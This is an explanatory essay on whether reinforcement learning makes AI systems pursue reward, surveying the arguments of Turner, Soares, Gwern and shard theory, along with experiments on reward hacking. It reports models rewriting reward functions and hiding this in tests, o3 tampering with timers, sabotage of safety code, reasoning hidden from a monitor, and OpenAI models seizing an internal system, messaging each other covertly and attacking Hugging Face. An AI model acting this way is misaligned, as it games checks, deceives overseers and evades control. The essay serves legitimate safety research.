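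Yudkowsky and Soares restated the position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplements. They don't assume that an AI will want reward. In a supplement on why an AI's goals would differ from its training target, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a collection of such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in a much smarter AI.

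Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on hard and varied tasks to favour minds that combine a model of the world with a search for plans, and they think even a little planning helps long before human-level intelligence. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting by behaviour, as reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. *The Road to Wanting* traces how this could develop gradually. A thermostat holds a temperature but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported on a digger wasp that left a cricket at its burrow while it checked inside. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and it did this forty times. A wasp from another colony gave up the routine after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.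 A driver who has memorized a list of turns is like the first wasp, while one who has learned the street map can plan a route between places they have never visited.

Soares adds, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that an AI can pursue a training target in this driven way without wanting that target in particular. Turner's thesis about reward therefore does not refute the argument. Turner answers it separately in the 2024 memo, saying that "training selects for goal-optimizers because they efficiently minimize loss" is too vague to tell us much about the goals of future systems.

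The driving example supports the claim about planning, but it is weaker support for the claim about wanting, since someone with a good map can plan a trip without wanting to take it. A commenter replying to Soares argues for the link differently, saying that a system that gets high reward across a very wide variety of situations probably wants reward, or something that consistently goes along with it. The commenter considers this close to a tautology and says it has little to do with long tasks. This is also the problem of broad training that Turner's 2022 essay left open.

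### Search and AlphaZero

The pseudonymous writer Gwern pressed a different objection in 2024: some systems trained by reinforcement plainly do optimize reward, because they plan. Gwern's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win. Before moving, it also builds a tree of possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position s in the tree it follows the move a with the highest value of

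Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where Q is the average value of the positions explored so far beyond that move, and u is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The network supplies the value of positions where the search stops. The rules supply the value of finished games.

Suppose the network has learned to rate captures highly and gives +0.6 to a position in which the program has just taken a bishop, though the opponent can then force checkmate with its second move. A shallow search stops at the capture and favours it, but a deeper one reaches the checkmate, which the rules score as −1, and rejects the capture. Gwern argues that with enough search every error of this kind disappears, because all the values then come from real results. On this view the network is only a cache that saves the search some work. Gwern also points out that such programs, when ahead, are known to give up pieces or territory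 to make a win more certain. They do this because their reward depends on whether they win, not on the margin.

Turner answered that AlphaZero searches over a learned evaluator, which reflects past reinforcement. The combined system might be aiming to win, to capture pieces, or to do something stranger that correlated with reward in the past. Turner added that if most of the optimization came from searching directly on the reward signal, reward would be the target.

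Gwern and Turner mean different things by "target". Gwern means what the whole system's choices approach as it searches more and corrects its errors, while Turner means what the system's decisions actually refer to at a given point. Gwern's sense is more useful for predicting how AlphaZero will play, because more search does push it toward winning. But no computer can search all of chess or Go, so the learned evaluator always has some influence. We also can't learn from AlphaZero whether a planner would seize its reward channel, because reward and winning are the same thing inside its search tree and no legal move changes how reward is assigned.

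The objection is clearest for systems that apply a reward function when they act. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This process selects for a high score even if the model writing the answers doesn't optimize for it. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* extends the worry to future planners that find unexpected strategies for maximizing an objective written in a few lines of code. The narrowed form of Turner's 2022 thesis concerns policy gradient methods without a planning model, so it doesn't cover such systems.

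Gwern also argues that a training algorithm that can't plan may still produce a network that can, and this argument does apply to those methods. For example, a network might choose between two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left. If someone swaps the rewards, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if it is trained on many such swaps and sees the rewards it receives. After a swap, it picks the wrong lever a few times and then switches, without any change to its weights. Gwern says it has learned the equivalent of a statistical model of the levers and uses that model to get reward.

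This shows that the update rule alone doesn't determine what a trained network pursues. The recurrent network also passes a small version of the test for a reward optimizer, since it follows reward to a new source. But Gwern points out that it could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches. A network running that rule would look like a reward optimizer at the levers but might not pursue reward anywhere else.

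Language models complicate the matter because they start by imitating people. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts them with a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does. A language model produces a given output almost entirely because a person would have written it in similar circumstances, whereas the brain-like AI produces it as part of a plan it adopted because of its current and past rewards. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning and explicit planning, the less imitation can explain the AI's behavior, and the more Gwern's objection applies.

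### Shards and the diamond story

A system could also begin as a bundle of habits and later turn itself into an optimizer. In an interview, Filan (2023) asked Quintin Pope whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimize one coherent goal or have a mishmash of desires that different situations activate. Pope and Turner had given their answer in 2022 with shard theory. In CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a shard is an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that certain situations activate. If a friend's smile triggers reward in someone's brain, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time the person acquires a friendship shard. The summary also retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to model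 where it might be.

Turner applied the theory to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which takes MIRI's diamond example but changes the task to building an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner thinks that trying to build a pure diamond maximizer would be a mistake. Using diamonds avoids the question of what humans value, and for the purposes of the story it doesn't matter whether the AI kills everyone.

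The story begins with a network that has learned about the world from data and from imitating people, so it already has a concept of diamond. Trainers reward it between 50 and 1,000 times for approaching diamonds, then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The updates connect that concept to the network's decisions and form a diamond shard. In the rest of the story, which Turner outlines on TurnTrout, the AI has to keep valuing diamonds until it is smart enough to manage changes to its own values. From then on it protects the shard, because an AI that lost interest in diamonds would make fewer of them. By the same reasoning, Turner expects a trash-loving robot to stay away from its button.

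Soares replied within days that training on diamonds would produce only an unintelligent robot that steers toward them. Soares argued that making it intelligent requires tasks that involve thought, and that rewards on those tasks would also promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the mazes and chess games were included to require thought, and that reinforcement might also recombine skills the network had copied from people into better skills than any of those people had. Turner accepted that the AI would also pick up other shards.

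Soares also expected the AI to learn values that only resemble valuing diamonds, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it would learn these instead of a diamond shard, rather than in addition to one, but agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the most likely ways for the story to fail.

Another critic pointed out that people who label diamonds make systematic mistakes, and a shard that fits the mistakes will earn reward slightly more often than one that fits real diamonds. Suppose the two shards disagree in 2% of 1,000 rewarded episodes. If each episode adds one unit of strength to every shard that favoured the rewarded action, the mistaken shard finishes at 1,000 and the diamond shard at 980, so diamonds keep nearly half the influence. If each disagreement instead doubles the relative strength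 of the shard that favoured the rewarded action, the mistaken shard ends up about a million times stronger. Turner conceded that such exponential growth would probably break his story as written, though perhaps not the general approach. The critic concluded that old arguments about agents optimizing reward often still hold when restated in Turner's terms. For example, "the agent will optimize X" becomes "shards that match X will outcompete the rest". How well this works depends on how shards actually compete inside a network, and neither Turner nor the critic had evidence on that.

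The deepest disagreement is about reflection. Soares argues that an AI's values after reflection depend heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts, and that the strongest value need not win. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection. Turner replied that the pleasure of mockery loses because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness, but a diamond shard would mostly compete with the AI's other shards for energy and materials, which they could share. He still called the objection a real concern. Another commenter thought that the AI would end up serving whichever shards were most closely tied to its planning, perhaps one for doing science or gaining power, and would treat the rest as quirks to plan around, like an urge to eat ice cream.

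Yudkowsky and Soares accept a good part of Turner's argument about self-protection. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* they describe an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. On reflection, it approves of this goal because having it leads to enormous cheesecakes. But they expect reflection to remove many of the values people would like an AI to have. An AI might be curious only because curiosity helps it find useful information. Once it can calculate the value of information directly, it may delete the impulse, unless it has come to value curiosity for its own sake. A diamond shard would be safer from deletion if the AI ultimately cared about diamonds, but whether training had achieved this is in dispute.

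In another discussion from the same period, someone asked Turner whether a mind made of shards would eventually become an expected-utility maximizer. Turner agreed that a wide range of such minds would, but called this a "somewhat mild statement". For example, an agent might care about dogs and diamonds, but have a dog shard that makes it daydream about dogs at work. It would end up with fewer diamonds and less time for dogs than it could have had, so both shards would favour a better way of making decisions, such as a utility function. The agent would design that function to serve what it already cares about, and would refuse one it could foresee filling the universe with meaningless dog-like and diamond-like squiggles.

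This is a larger concession than Turner makes it sound, because theories of ideal agents may then describe the end state fairly well, even if we can learn what the resulting agent will want only from its history of reinforcement. The questioner also pointed out that the shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, or that competition might push AIs to become optimizers before they were ready. And a utility function that suited the AI's shards perfectly might still be terrible for people. Turner broadly agrees with that last point in his 2023 review of Yudkowsky's list, where he says the main difficulty is that training may give an AI values that nobody wanted.

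## What trained systems have been found to pursue

In early 2023 Turner moved from theory to experiments. Shard theory predicts that a trained network will pursue several goals, each active only in some situations. A team he supervised looked for such goals in a small network that had learned to solve mazes.

### The maze network

Other researchers had used PPO to train the network to steer a mouse through random mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always within a five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) placed the cheese elsewhere and recorded what the mouse did in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

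The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in many of the others it passed the cheese and headed for the corner. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the team accounted for how far the mouse would have to walk. For a planner that weighed cheese against corners, only the walking distance would matter, since the mouse can't go through walls. The result fits better with an attraction to cheese that becomes active when the cheese looks close.

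The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Swapping in their values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, though this worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team missed.

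This is roughly what Turner had expected. Training had strengthened two things that went along with reward, and the situation affected which one guided the network's behavior. But the network has only 3.5 million parameters and had been trained only on pictures of mazes. It had little chance to form a concept of reward, so the experiment couldn't show whether a system with that concept would pursue reward.

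### Turner's correction and forecast

Language models do have a concept of reward, and by 2025 developers and users regularly observed model behavior that they called reward hacking. In December 2025 Turner argued that this behavior did not show that the models were pursuing reward. Since 2016 the term "reward hacking" had covered both specification gaming and the pursuit of reward itself, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner said nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

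Turner's main evidence on tampering comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary put the figure at 45 of 32,768, including seven trials in which the model also changed tests that would have exposed it. Both rates are below 0.2%, which is consistent with Turner's view. But the result is weak evidence about reward optimization without tampering, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had good data on that.

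Turner also withdrew a 2022 argument that reward-seeking was unlikely to become a system's main goal because it would have to develop early in training, when systems know nothing about reward. Language models have already read about reward, so they can think about it from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts like any others. Turner added that models may also have learned the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and may behave that way once they think of themselves as smart AIs. For these reasons, Turner came to consider reward optimization more likely.

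Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not turn a system into a reward optimizer "spontaneously". To prove this wrong, someone would have to publish a system that, given a clear choice, prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The system would have to learn this from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Turner made a further forecast that could be refuted only with added evidence that the behaviour does not come from training on text about AI, such as a replication in a model that was never trained on such text.

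The condition about influencing the reward signal makes the forecast harder to disprove than it looks. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires only that it reliably choose reward over the task. A model that always did what its grader rewarded, but never influenced the grading, would meet that definition without disproving the forecast.

### The same rewards in a different context

If training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, then rewarding a right action taken for the wrong reasons should cause trouble. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested a version of this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems together with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. A prompt urged the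 model to do this if necessary and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model special-cased the wrong test in 28% of its answers.

The team drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and threw out any that still contained special-casing. This left 146 examples of honest code with the reasoning that preceded it. The team trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. Afterwards the model special-cased more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the team left the original prompt in the training data, the rate fell.

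The reasoning in the examples is the likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect test but then wrote the correct function. Such thoughts are a response to the original prompt, so training on them without that prompt teaches the model to bring them up unasked.

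Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to produce, so training strengthened it directly, as it did the code. Turner's original claim was about computations inside the network. One commenter pointed out that an update makes whatever internal change most easily raises the probability of the same text, and that this change need not strengthen the computation that first produced it. Training on the code alone would have helped to separate the effect of learning the reasoning text from the effect of reinforcing internal computations, and Azarbal agreed that it would be a valuable test.

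The effect also depended on how much the model cheated before training. GPT-4o cheated more after training on the same examples, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. All three still cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models game their tests today. In later work Azarbal used the mechanism to reduce misbehaviour, by generating answers under a prompt that discourages it and then reinforcing them under a more permissive prompt.

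A larger experiment at Anthropic, published in November 2025, changed the prompt while leaving the cheating in place. The researchers trained models on coding tasks from real training runs that they knew could be exploited, and made sure the models knew about the exploits. The models learned to game the tests and then misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to write code for a safety research project, one model sabotaged it 12% of the time. According to Rogero's survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

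Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still gamed the tests more than 99% of the time. The rewarded acts were much the same with and without permission, so a list of them would not have predicted the difference. Turner's approach at least directs attention to the right question, which is what those acts reinforced. Gaming the tests may strengthen a disposition to cheat when the prompt forbids it, but only a habit of doing what is permitted when the prompt allows it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works, and that others have found gaps in it.

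*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to inoculate a model by giving it the permission in advance, through training on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming the reward as compatible with being aligned. The model then trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by hardcoding answers or by quitting before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, perhaps because the belief was not active when the model cheated or because the documents never instilled it deeply enough.

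Models also differ in how easily they learn to exploit tests. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 models learned to do so very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new exploits much more readily. As with the trash robot's button, what training reinforces depends on what the system already tends to do.

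### Cheating on purpose

Early examples of specification gaming were mostly accidents. A boat in a racing game went in circles collecting points because random exploration had led it there. The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that newer models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. It cites the independent evaluator METR, which found attempts to cheat in 1 to 2% of the tasks it gave to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It wrote code that copied the reference solution's output, called this a "cheating route" in a comment, and eventually tampered with the time measurements so that it could record any time.

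The cases from 2026 are more serious. According to Rogero, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. Prompts that discourage cheating do not reliably help. In a 2025 METR test where the model cheated 80% of the time, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

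In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. For more than two months before that, the models had been exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed, then patched the holes and continued training. Turner's question about what training had reinforced has a fairly direct answer here, because the models had been benefiting from exploiting the system for weeks.

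Turner's distinction between gaming a specification and tampering with reward is hard to apply to some of these cases, such as o3 rewriting a timer. One commenter on Turner's December 2025 post suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not as part of the function. That is a reasonable convention, but by Turner's own criteria, deceiving the process that assigns reward is an attempt to influence the signal, and a false time deceives that process. Either way, the example would not refute the forecast, because o3 cheated far too rarely.

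Another commenter took a middle position, which fits the evidence of 2025 better than either extreme. In this view, o3 wants to "solve the task", but its idea of the task includes tampering with the tests, so it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward given the chance, or that it wants to solve tasks in this way outside certain kinds of coding. But if training keeps pushing models in this direction, they could become unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer.

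In a further reply, someone asked why the difference matters, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to seize. It may not matter to someone whose servers a model has attacked, but it affects the choice of remedy. Better tests will help a lot if the model's goal is to pass tests. If its goal is the reward itself, better tests won't change that goal, and developers also have to protect whatever records the reward.

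### Telling motives apart

Even an explicit statement in a model's written reasoning does little to establish its motive. A model may write that it should do something "to get higher reward", and Turner lists several possible explanations. The model may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in the text it has read. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may value reward for its own sake, which is the only one of these explanations that the 2022 essay argued against.

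A model can also stop mentioning what it does in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by training a model against a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the model stopped writing about its cheating but cheated only slightly less often. The training discouraged writing about cheating more than cheating itself, so anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought it was going much better than it was.

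Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a model is pursuing either, because when a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and a model that cares about the grader act identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

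They tried this on an early and a late checkpoint from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that pursued only the task would break its promise under both beliefs. A model that followed its developers would break it mainly when leadership wanted the task finished, but the opposite happened. The late checkpoint followed the grader, and in some runs it openly called the broken promise a deception in its reasoning. The 87% figure is close to the rate before the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that honesty is rewarded. Documents about honesty may also make a model more honest just by raising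 the subject, but both copies read such documents, so this does not explain the gap between them.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempts models to falsify a report, and in choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints, the later ones generally followed the grader's preferences more than the earlier ones did. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The method also mostly gave the right answer for models the team had deliberately trained to please one party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

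Specification gaming can apparently grow into a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. When choosing between two coding styles, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training increased the shift in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. None of the documents mentioned the exploits, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain these increases.

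Some evidence also comes from inside models. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is closer than the perfect-labels experiment to what Turner had in mind in 2022, because the computation that helps earn the reward is hidden and concerns the grader.

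The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. It also relies on invented documents to change a model's beliefs, and *Shallow Beliefs* gives reason for caution about how deep such changes go. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the usual procedure before models would act on the documents, and in some tasks the models still rarely recalled them. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it for something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

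When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up the task in 91% of runs, well above Turner's threshold of 70%. This does not strictly refute his forecast, because the result covers only one kind of task and the model did not try to alter the grading. Still, the result fits the mechanism Turner described in 2025 better than it fits the forecast. In that mechanism, a model that has already learned what graders are will sometimes think about them during training, and if those thoughts help it score well, training will strengthen them.
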